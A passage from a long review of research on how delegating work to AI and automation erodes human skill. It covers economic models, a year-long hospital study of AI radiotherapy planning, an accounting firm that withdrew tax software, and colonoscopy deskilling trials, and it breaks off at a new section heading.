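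If a company fixed the share of delegated tasks, *p*, skill would settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) from any starting point. With Δ at 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, someone who always delegated a fifth of their tasks would end with a skill of 0.67. When delegation depends on results instead, the person either reaches full skill and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill entirely.

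In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a worker's starting point decides whether she ends with full skill or none. By their formulas, a claims handler with a skill of 0.5, working with an AI of equal skill, ends with full skill if she starts by delegating 30 percent of her tasks and with none if she starts at 36 percent. The dividing line is one third. If she starts at 20 percent, she reaches full skill with that AI but loses all her skill with an AI whose skill is 0.7. With the better AI, at Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, her skill first rises slightly, to about 0.53, then falls as she relies more on the AI.

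Huang and Vishnoi prove the general result that a better AI enlarges the set of starting points from which skill collapses. They also prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI, and may well gain from using it at first, later performs worse than they would have without it. This gap is permanent unless the person regains full skill, in which case it eventually closes.

They stress that skill can be lost without any conflict of interest. A target can still favour the AI, because their measure of performance may include time and effort as well as accuracy. If the feedback a claims handler gets is the number of claims settled per week, the AI assistant will score higher than she does even when its decisions are no better than hers. In one variant of the model, people overrate the AI and more of them end up without skill. A throughput metric that ignores errors would plausibly have the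 same effect.

The permanent loss of performance depends on the strong assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually does perfect work while the AI never does. A person who has lost all skill performs as well as the AI, so the lasting shortfall is (1 − θₐ)², or 0.25 for an AI with θₐ = 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with θₐ = 0.9. Better AI makes skill more likely to collapse but reduces the resulting loss of performance. Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a description of how such a system can behave and have not fitted it to data on real workers.

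### Better tools and less effort

The users in Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, respond to a better tool by trying less hard. Each weighs today's output against the effort it takes and ignores what that effort does for future skill. Output grows, at a diminishing rate, with a total made up of effort *e* and the joint contribution *h* of skill and AI. The worker aims for the total *x** at which more effort stops being worth its cost, and so supplies

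*e* = *x** − *h*

or nothing, if skill and AI already exceed *x**. As long as skill stays fixed this is harmless, and a better tool never lowers output. But in the full model, people move up a level of skill faster when they make more effort, and slip down a level at a constant rate μ.

In an invented example with two levels of skill, output is the square root of the total and a unit of effort costs half a unit of output, which makes *x** equal to 1. Novices have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 1, and skill and AI add together. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.1 + *e*, and experts become novices again at a rate of 1. Average output without AI is set to 100.

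| AI assistance | Novice's effort | Experts in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 52% | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 109 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 9% | 104 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9% | 126 |

Between the second and third rows, the tool improves for everyone. Experts produce more and novices produce the same, but the average falls because far fewer people become experts. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Beyond an assistance level of 1.0, novices are already making no effort, so further improvements to the tool raise output again.

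For two levels of skill, Aouad and colleagues work out when output rises, falls and rises again as AI improves. Learning has to be sensitive enough to AI, relative to the gain in output, and skill has to decay fast enough. Otherwise better AI only raises output. They expect the problem mainly with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, and rarely with foundational skills that people hardly forget. They also prove that the drop in output can be arbitrarily large for some choices of the model's functions, but this doesn't show how large it is likely to be. They report that the paradox also occurs when workers plan ahead, so short-sightedness matters less than it seems to.

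Their second paradox is that a more reliable tool can reduce output even when skill doesn't change. Suppose a tool either completes a task or contributes nothing, and an unskilled worker must decide how hard to try before knowing which. Suppose also that the worker values avoiding the effort at a fifth of the output it would produce, so trying is worthwhile only if the tool has more than a 20 percent chance of failing. If the tool works 75 percent of the time, the worker still does the task by hand, and every task gets done. If it works 85 percent of the time, the worker stops trying, and 15 percent of tasks fail. Better incentives could restore the effort, but in the full model, less effort today also leads to less skill later.

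Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor study the same temptation from the employer's side in the working paper *Use It or Slowly Lose It*. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast episode, Shumsky and Taylor explain that workers may earn bonuses for good output without bearing the full cost of mistakes. Workers check an AI they know is bad, and a perfect one needs no checking. With an AI between these extremes, the employer has to pay workers more to stay alert, and a better tool can reduce profits because checking then feels even less worthwhile. Making skills easier to relearn can also backfire, because people then expect to catch up later. For highly complex tasks, their model often ends with either a workforce of mostly non-experts who rely on AI or one of experts who stay fully engaged.

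### The skill an employer keeps in reserve

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the firm decides how much of a job to route through the worker, a share *h*, over two periods. The AI fails with probability π, and the firm then has only the worker's own skill to fall back on. When the AI does function it outperforms the worker, so involving the worker costs output. In each period the worker closes a fraction of the gap between their own skill and the AI's level equal to

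(1 − π)[*h*(φπ + γ) − γ]

where φ is the strength of learning and γ here is the strength of erosion. When the expression is negative, the gap widens. The firm can hold skill steady only by setting *h* to γ/(φπ + γ). With the values in one of the paper's illustrations (φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3), that means routing 57 percent of the work through the worker if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. Skill becomes harder to maintain just as the firm comes to need it less often.

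The firm's best policy is to aim for a target level of skill in the second period, which balances the value of a capable substitute against lost output now and higher wages later. In the same illustration, the policy can change abruptly with the expected failure rate. If the firm expects the AI to fail 35 percent of the time in the second period, it keeps workers with a skill below about 0.22 fully involved, gives some practice to those up to about 0.29, and gives none to anyone more skilled. If it expects a failure rate of 30 percent, it gives no practice to anyone. Improving the AI's output when it functions doesn't affect this decision, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails.

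This firm foresees the loss, much as Caosun and Aral's manager does, but it leaves out the value of the skill to other people. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm will not pay for training that workers can use at other firms, and *Managing the Human Fallback* proves a similar result for practice. If workers can leave but respond only weakly to how much skill a job would build, the firm gives them less practice than it would if they had to stay.

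If workers respond strongly to how much they would learn in a job, a firm that competes for them can end up giving more practice than one whose workers cannot leave. In the paper's model, every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, so a firm that wants to attract people has to offer them a job in which they will learn. In the final period, such a firm gives practice mainly to people just below the AI's level, for whom extra skill is worth most, whereas a firm whose workers cannot leave gives it mainly to the least skilled. Claims handlers would benefit only if they could tell, before taking a job, which insurer would keep them in practice.

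### Juniors, seniors and shared knowledge

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with two cohorts, in a single-author working paper from September 2026, revised in October. Juniors do the tasks that AI covers well, a share *c* of the total, and seniors do the rest. AI suppliers extend this coverage each year whatever the firm does, because they learn from all their customers. Juniors turn into seniors only through unaided practice on tasks that AI does not cover. The firm therefore forms new seniors at a rate proportional to

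number of juniors × share of their work done unaided × (1 − *c*)

The firm needs more juniors as *c* grows, which partly offsets the shrinkage in the last term, but only up to a point. Even if juniors never delegated anything, raising coverage from half of all tasks to four fifths would cut the rate by 36 percent, because *c*(1 − *c*) falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

In Catrinescu's baseline, the number of juniors is lowest in 2027, and their share of the workforce then rises from 58 percent to 66 percent by 2035. No manager in the model decides to stop producing seniors, but the firm runs short of them in 2032. It loses no output until then, and the loss is only 1.5 percent of its tasks in 2035 and 9 percent in 2050. A firm that tracked only output would therefore see almost nothing wrong for a decade. But its capacity for work that AI cannot do shrinks much more, by between 41 and 79 percent over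 the years from 2035 to 2050.

The model's dates deserve little weight. Catrinescu assumed the adoption curve, which starts in November 2022, rather than deriving it from firms' decisions. Junior numbers are certain to turn only once adoption levels off, so the 2027 date comes largely from the assumed curve. Catrinescu also calls the rate at which AI absorbs expert judgement the model's least identified parameter. The model keeps seniors at full skill for simplicity, although the paper cites evidence that experienced people lose skill too.

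Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a similar process for a whole society. As Aouad and colleagues and Catrinescu describe their paper, good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the individual case. People who work things out for themselves add to general knowledge, but they have no reason to take into account how this benefits others. AI agents reduce that effort, and the economy can tip into a state in which general knowledge vanishes even though everyone still gets high-quality personal advice. Catrinescu gives the example of Stack Overflow, a public forum for programming questions that supplied much of the coding knowledge on which developers trained the first language models. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models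 existed. Somebody who asks a chatbot instead of a forum does not necessarily know any less, but the answer is no longer posted where others can find it.

### Where the models disagree

All the models of AI use assume that people practise less when AI does more, and lose skill when they practise less. Their agreement on this therefore adds no evidence that it happens. The models do show that, under these assumptions, skill can fall whether the decision-maker is a patient planner, someone who acts from habit, a worker saving effort or a firm with a reserve to maintain, and that none of them could have foreseen the loss from early output figures.

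The models differ on whether a warning would help. Repenning and Sterman's managers misread what they see, and Huang and Vishnoi's users look only at past results, so either group might act differently if someone explained the delay. Caosun and Aral's manager already knows about it, and Aouad and colleagues find that foresight does not remove the paradox they describe.

The models also imply different effects from a temporary period of work without AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it can move a person across the dividing line, after which their own good results keep delegation low. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the long-run share of experts depends only on the current tool, so the benefit would fade once the tool came back.

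The papers also differ on the effect of better AI. Huang and Vishnoi find that it puts more people at risk, and Aouad and colleagues find that it always shifts the workforce toward lower skill, whatever happens to output. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the effect depends on the kind of improvement. More reliable AI reduces practice when workers cannot leave, but can increase or reduce it when they can leave. AI that does better work when it functions gives a firm competing for staff a reason to offer more practice.

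### Whether the lost skill will still be needed

Most adults are slow at long division, and it does them no harm because a calculator is always available and always right. If AI keeps improving, the same may be true of a handler who cannot settle a claim unaided, and an employer who paid her to stay in practice would have wasted the money. The models give this objection considerable support. In the last row of the table above, output is at its highest with hardly any experts left. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the disadvantage of having no skill shrinks toward zero as the AI approaches perfection. In Catrinescu's, the suppliers eventually take on most of the work that the missing seniors would have done.

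Taylor replies, in the Tuck School of Business podcast, that as AI improves, people give it harder problems, so there will always be some tasks it does badly. This is a good reason to expect demand for some human skill, but it does not show that anyone will need the particular skill that was lost. The old skill would still matter if people had to learn easy cases before they could handle hard ones. Catrinescu assumes they do not, and holds that practising tasks the tool can do only builds fluency it already supplies, and that juniors should start on work it cannot do. On that view, much of the old skill is obsolete, and the danger is that people will not develop the new one.

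AI is less reliable than a calculator, which weakens the comparison between them. Shumsky describes asking an AI for help with a mathematical proof and getting a perfect answer, then giving it a different problem a few minutes later and getting garbage. People could safely forget arithmetic because they did not need it to check the calculator. *Managing the Human Fallback* implies that whether a firm can do without human skill depends much more on how often its AI fails than on how good the AI is at its best. A handler's ability to draft a decision could therefore become obsolete years before her ability to notice a wrong one.

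Some knowledge may also remain unavailable to the suppliers. Catrinescu's examples are knowledge of a firm's clients, its old computer systems, and the reasons for a decision made in 2019. By the paper's figures, this exception is modest, because in the baseline the firm loses less than 1 percent of its tasks in this category before 2050.

Even if a skill is becoming obsolete, an employer has to know when it is safe to lose it. An insurer with nobody who can settle a claim by hand could still learn a good deal from complaints and reopened files. But customers do not complain when they are overpaid, as Kerr's insurer found. To find overpayments, the company would need a person who could work out the right payment, or a second system that it had good reason to trust to do so.

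## Long studies inside two workplaces

The models are based on the assumption that people who hand work over practise less and therefore lose skill. To find out whether this happens in a real organisation, and how staff and managers see it, researchers have to observe the same people for months or interview them in detail afterwards. One group followed hospital staff through their first year with an AI planning system. Another reconstructed how an accounting firm came to depend on automated software, and what happened when the firm withdrew it.

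### A year of AI-assisted treatment planning

Radiotherapy has to deliver enough radiation to control a tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it, and the treatment cannot be reversed. A doctor called a radiation oncologist directs the patient's care. A dosimetrist drafts the plan for aiming the dose, and a medical physicist tunes the machines. Several plans may be valid for the same patient, so a dosimetrist working by hand may draft a few and compare them.

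In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial AI system they call RadPlan during its first twelve months of routine use at a North American hospital group with five sites. RadPlan proposes a dose plan, which clinicians review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

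Early on, planning was 15 percent faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. "These numbers are gold," one administrator said. At the first workshop, in month 2, only a few people mentioned that staff were starting to take shortcuts.

The researchers observed one of these shortcuts directly. A dosimetrist with ten years' experience normally drafted three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two when she had RadPlan's proposal. She later said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering because the AI was fast and its plans were decent. No error followed, and plan quality stayed within accepted limits. Ehsan and colleagues report that several other dosimetrists also explored fewer alternatives, but the counts of drafted plans come from her alone.

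Drafting one or two plans instead of three or four saves time, but it also removes between a third and three quarters of the drafting she used to do by hand. Ehsan and colleagues do not explain how the 15 percent gain was calculated, or how much of it came from the AI's speed and how much from people drafting fewer alternatives. The hospital may therefore have counted some skipped practice as efficiency. The managers in Repenning and Sterman's work made a similar mistake when staff took hours from training and the managers credited those hours to the pressure they had applied.

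How much staff relied on RadPlan depended on the case and on their experience. For simple tumours and standard protocols, even sceptics thought it reasonable to accept its proposal and move on. An oncologist with 20 years' experience ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, but less experienced staff sometimes trusted it in complex cases too. The researchers expect the greatest harm among newer dosimetrists who have not yet mastered manual planning. This harm would be missed skill formation, which the researchers did not measure.

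By about the third month, staff said their judgement had changed. "My intuition is rusting," said an oncologist with 16 years' experience. He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now he did so less often. A physicist with 21 years' experience said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect. Both men were describing their ability to check plans, which is the skill a hospital most needs to keep if AI drafts them.

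### "What exactly is the problem?"

One administrator answered such worries by asking, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The question was fair, because none of the usual measures (speed, throughput and accuracy) had worsened. The clinicians could offer only a feeling in reply. To give a better answer, they would have needed a record of how well they planned without the AI, both before and after it was introduced.

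Around the middle of the year their reports became more specific. By month 9, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said that they planned by hand more slowly and less well than a year earlier. One of them said that she had become slower without RadPlan and would struggle to keep up with the caseload without it. Her concern about the caseload is weak evidence of lost skill. Faster planning had allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so she might have struggled with the larger caseload even if she still planned by hand as well as ever.

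The researchers also ran an informal test during a workshop, asking a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without AI. Both finished, but they took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. One participant spoke of having unlearned optimisations once known by heart. Lost skill could explain this, but so could a difficult case or nerves in front of colleagues. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how long the exercise took or give earlier times for comparison. They cite a study in which endoscopists did worse without AI after working with it, but they took no such measurements themselves.

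The figures mattered most when staff discussed what to do. An oncologist said AI should help with the grunt work without weakening their instincts, and another participant replied that this was why they needed time to practise by hand. The administrator who had asked what the problem was said, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The oncologist whose intuition was rusting asked what would happen when the AI failed and they had forgotten how to think. Others then recalled near-misses they had never connected with a loss of skill.

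Without denying that practice had value, the administrator was predicting that nobody could win approval for it, because the time it took would show up in a figure that everyone knew and its benefit would not. Another administrator said that the board wanted productivity to rise by 20 percent. If planning takes 15 percent less time, staff can finish about 18 percent more plans in the same hours, already short of the target. Setting aside one hour in twenty for practice that produced no usable plan would cut the gain to about 12 percent. One oncologist got round this by recording a weekly manual session as quality assurance for the AI.

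### How far to trust the hospital's reports

Most of the evidence of lost skill is self-reported, and participants may have overstated the loss. The interviewers asked specifically about quick approvals and skipped exploratory work. In the workshops, participants reviewed records of their own planning and labelled parts of them as early signs of harm or harm that was becoming lasting. By month 9, they had been discussing rusting intuition for half a year. Those discussions may have helped them notice a real decline, or led them to mistake an ordinary bad week for one.

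They also had jobs to protect, and some feared that managers would come to see them as expensive supervisors for the AI. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. Ehsan and colleagues report that the team used such records to fend off a staff cut. The records also suggest that the team could still catch serious faults, even if they had become slower at drafting.

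Interviews could also understate the loss of skill. If people lose skill without noticing, they won't report it in interviews, and the staff who spoke up may have been the most reflective ones.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of RadPlan from that of a growing caseload or any other change that year. Partway through, the researchers responded to early complaints by adding a display that showed which colleagues had changed earlier plans and why. Participants said this sharpened their manual skills, so the reports from month 9 do not describe AI use alone. It is also hard to tell how many different people reported a decline, because some speaker labels do not match the list of participants. For instance, the remark about unlearned optimisations is attributed to a dosimetrist but labelled as a physicist's.

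The study is strong because the researchers observed the change as it happened. They saw a dosimetrist draft fewer plans while every figure was favourable, and they heard her explain why. Someone who arrived after an accident would have had to rely on people's memories for both.

### Software that did the tax work

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, had to rely on interviewees' memories, and they found their subject by accident. In November 2016 they were asking staff at a northern European accounting firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software had done for them until the firm withdrew it in 2015. The researchers returned several times up to 2020 and held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the company that sold the software.

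The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was automation, not AI in the current sense. The case is still relevant because the accountants had delegated a task that requires judgement and for which they were legally responsible. It is also unusual because the software was reliable, which gave the accountants better grounds for trusting it than most people have for trusting a language model.

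The task was fixed-asset management. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, and each year's share is called depreciation. In the firm's country, depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount reported for tax, and an accountant has to track the difference. Suppose a company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts and €15,000 for tax. After three years the two sets of figures are €15,000 apart, and if nobody has recorded the difference, somebody has to work out why. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

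Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought specialised software. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. Questions from the tax office, once routine, became rare. When one arrived, the software often had a suitable answer ready to copy.

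The firm took some precautions. It appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. The software could show how it had reached a figure, and its supplier offered training. All of this was available for seven years, but most of the accountants made little use of it.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attention that keep a skill alive, and describe how each one weakened.

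| Kind of attention | What it involves | How it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Doing the steps, or following how the software does them | Accountants rarely opened the explanations and stopped asking where figures came from |
| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with tax law and professional guidance | They tuned out in training, because the supplier built each change in the law into the software |
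| Output assessment | Checking a report before it goes to the tax office | They submitted reports and copied prepared answers without examining them |

On this account, accountants could have used the software without losing their skill by keeping up all three kinds of attention while it ran. Caosun and Aral assume the opposite in their model, where only unaided work counts as practice. Bainbridge would probably have agreed with them, since she thought operators come to understand a process by acting on it. The firm's experience cannot show which view is right, because so few of its accountants tried to follow what the software was doing.

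### Four loops

To explain the decline, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapt a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". Someone relieves a symptom with a quick remedy, which makes the slower and more lasting remedy less likely. A tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly is a familiar example. At the firm, the symptom was a tedious and difficult task, and there were four loops:

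- **Mindfulness.** A burdensome task makes accountants pay attention. Attention builds skill, and skill makes the task less of a burden.
- **Reliance.** A burdensome task makes accountants hand it to the software, which relieves them at once.
- **Individual skill erosion.** Reliance makes accountants complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task becomes harder for them, which increases their need for the software.
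- **Organisational skill erosion.** Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers become complacent and stop enforcing training. Accountants then pay still less attention and lose more skill.

The first two loops are alternative ways of solving the same problem. Reliance has the advantage because it works immediately, whereas attention takes effort at first and only saves effort much later. The other two loops then weaken attention further.

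In the organisational loop, accountants who rely on the software have time for other work, which improves the firm's figures for efficiency, productivity and return on investment. Managers who see these figures find no business case for maintaining a skill that nobody seems to miss. The figures and the software were both correct, but neither showed what the accountants could do without the software.

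The individual loop has a gap while the software is running, because the task gets harder only for someone who tries to do it by hand, and none of the accountants was trying. They never felt the added difficulty during those years, so it could not have driven them to rely on the software more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues allow for this by calling the extra burden latent. It had an effect only after the software was gone, when the accountants pleaded with managers to build similar functions into the new system.

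The loss of skill did not lower the firm's output, because the supplier kept the software up to date. In Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, such a loss eventually does lower output.

### Why nobody noticed

The accountants saw no danger because the reports were right. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained. The explanations built into the software may have added to the accountants' confidence, since someone who could look something up at any time had little reason to learn it.

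Managers were in much the same position. The team leader, whom the researchers call John, said they had mainly been concerned with getting the work right. The firm encouraged accountants to attend outside training but required it only of the key user, and it never assessed anyone's skill at fixed-asset work. Having one expert on the team may have hidden the problem further, because someone could always answer a hard question.

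Some people in the unit may have been aware that skills could erode. John said that they had not recognised this possibility at the time, but when the researchers sorted the interview material into categories, one category was for raising the possibility and not acting on it. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the work well, learned how far skills had eroded when she asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant replied that they came from the software's report.

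### The withdrawal

In 2015 senior managers decided to replace several systems with a single one to improve efficiency, which was also why the firm had adopted its fixed-asset software. They did not realise how much work that software did, and the new system had no equivalent functions, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

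*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper on the same firm, describes why the accountants could not prevent the trouble. Managers ignored some of their requests for the new system, and the accountants did not know everything the old software had been doing. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out. It turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences, and nobody allocated them for two years.

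The dosimetrists who planned by hand in the workshop were slower, but they still knew what a plan required. The accountants no longer knew everything their task involved. A slow worker can ask for more time, but someone who doesn't know a step exists will leave it out and believe the work is complete.

The firm discovered the errors some months after the change, when the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The accountants could not find the cause, so the firm called in consultants from the company whose software it had just dropped. The consultants traced the discrepancies in a spreadsheet and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

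The two papers differ on some details. In the 2018 version, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that the accountants noticed the mismatch and that the firm had used the software for over a decade. In the 2023 version, outsiders raised the matter after seven years of use. Both give the same cause for the error, but the differences are a reminder that the researchers pieced events together from people's recollections.

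### How the firm recovered

The accountants relearned the work partly by studying the old software. They could still open past client records in it, and they copied its finished tax forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated each figure. They read the software's manual, the tax rules and professional literature, and they asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. They also worked through difficult cases together and wrote manuals.

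The firm organised workshops and sent accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. It also changed the team leader's role. He would no longer routinely tell people what was right or wrong, and would help only when the team could not find the answer. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to change systems, skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps again.

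John called the period excruciating. One accountant who had done mostly general accounting now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and disliked it. Nobody measured the cost or the speed of relearning, so the case can't be used to set the recovery rate that the formal models have to assume. Recovery depended on the old records having survived, the supplier being willing to sell its help, and John and Carol already knowing the work. A firm that waited until its last experienced people had retired would have had less to draw on.

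Some staff were learning the work for the first time rather than recovering a lost skill. One accountant had never done fixed-asset work before the software arrived, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that the tool had kept her from developing the skill. In their later paper, they use "skill erosion" for both losing a skill and never developing it, which makes it harder to tell how much the experienced accountants forgot.

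### What the accounting case can establish

The accountants' difficulties are better evidence than the hospital interviews in one respect, because the accountants had to do real work without the software and their clients' balance sheets were wrong. However, only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and no researcher had tested them before, during or after the years of automation. The errors also had more than one cause, since the firm had removed an important function and lost its key user. A fully skilled team would presumably have noticed the missing function, but it might still have struggled with the extra work.

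A study of one firm cannot show how often this happens. The researchers had chosen the firm to study accounting automation in general, and they turned to the loss of skill only because some of its accountants were struggling. A firm that kept similar software without difficulty, or withdrew it smoothly, would not have prompted such a study. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed comparing similar organisations that had kept or dropped the same software, which would help. For the 2023 paper they instead showed the loops in their model to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who recognised the problem and found the model useful. Their response makes the explanation plausible, but it does not test whether complacency caused the loss of skill.

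One could also conclude that the firm's mistake was to withdraw the software. Its accountants had let a skill lapse for seven years, with no visible harm until managers took away a tool that worked. John saw some good in going back to working without the software, because people who understood the work would notice software errors. But he also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the better choice.

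The strongest reply is that losing the skill limits the firm's freedom to choose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a firm without the skill depends on its supplier, which can then demand better terms for itself. Managers at the accounting firm believed they were making an ordinary decision about computer systems. They could not have taken the lost skill into account, because they did not know that their staff could no longer do the work.

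### Effort, targets and intent

The researchers did not describe anyone in either workplace who delegated because a bonus or personal target depended on it. The dosimetrist accepted the AI's plans because they were quick and decent. The accountants were glad to give up a tedious job and trusted the software to do it. These motives resemble the one in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, where a worker delegates to save effort. An employer that dropped its output targets but kept the tool might see much the same reliance.

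The effect of the measures is easier to see among managers. The accounting firm saw good figures and concluded that it did not need to enforce training. At the hospital, an administrator had reason to expect that a request for practice time would fail because the figures were good. The two studies are therefore better evidence of why organisations fail to protect a skill than of why individuals stop using it.

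The two studies also offer some evidence about intent. If managers at the accounting firm had wanted less skilled and more replaceable staff, they would have welcomed the discovery that the accountants had lost the skill. Instead they paid for courses and made attendance compulsory, and when the accountants asked for the old functions back, managers replied that the knowledge should belong to people and not to a computer system. Intent at the hospital is harder to judge. Its administrators had heard the warning by the end of the year, so they could no longer say they had not foreseen a loss, but the study ended before they had decided whether to accept it in exchange for faster planning.

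## Tests of performance when the AI is taken away

Nobody had tested how well the dosimetrists in the radiotherapy study planned by hand before the AI arrived. Other researchers have measured what people can do alone, either by taking the AI away or by choosing a time when it is off.

The results people achieve with AI don't show how well they would perform without it, because they combine the person's contribution with the tool's. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can develop into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the live video that looks like a growth. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1 percent of patients with the software and in 46.6 percent without it.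 A hospital whose own rate rose to 59 percent after it bought the software would be right to call that an improvement. But it could not tell from that rate whether its doctors would still find adenomas in 47 percent of patients if the software failed, or in only 40 percent.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of how people use AI come mostly from skilled workers and do not show who is learning what. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they mostly involve students and novices and do not follow them through years of ordinary work.

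An unaided score also needs a comparison, and it reflects effort as well as skill.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced detection software, the doctors could use it on some days but not others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

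They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true drops reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with the roughly 184 they would have found at the earlier rate.

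Nobody knows how many of those patients had an adenoma, so the rate could have fallen because the doctors missed more or because there were fewer adenomas to find. The study was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. A heavier workload after the software arrived could also have lowered the rate, if it left doctors less time to look.

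The mix of patients can change such a rate. In a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, the higher-risk group's share of all patients would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. The Polish study used a different measure, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small change in the mix would not explain the drop. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the software arrived. A seasonal effect or an existing trend is harder to rule out, because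 the study covered only six months.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. That describes a loss of effort more than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to AI assistance may search less thoroughly without it, even though she would still recognise any adenoma she looked at. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study that fits this account, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A lower detection rate could reflect either kind of loss, and both are equally bad for the patient.

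### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect. He also worked on the Norwegian trial, which tested for the same loss differently. Its 13 endoscopists worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 procedures.

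Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The experienced doctors did so in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before the AI phase, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. The software helped the less experienced group while it was on, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, although the researchers had expected a lasting improvement.

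They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the tool, which would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital whose software fails during the working day.

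The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from roughly 23 to 31 percent, so a fall of five points is compatible with the data. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software on than without it. Some may have paid it little attention, in which case they never relied on it and removing it would not have affected their performance.

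The less experienced doctors are hard to judge for another reason. Their final-phase procedures took place, on average, about two years after their first in the trial, and people normally improve with that much practice. An unchanged detection rate could therefore mean that they missed learning they would otherwise have done. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues say the passage of time also complicates a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall over three years of AI use and the better endoscopists improved faster.

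### Programmers who learned less

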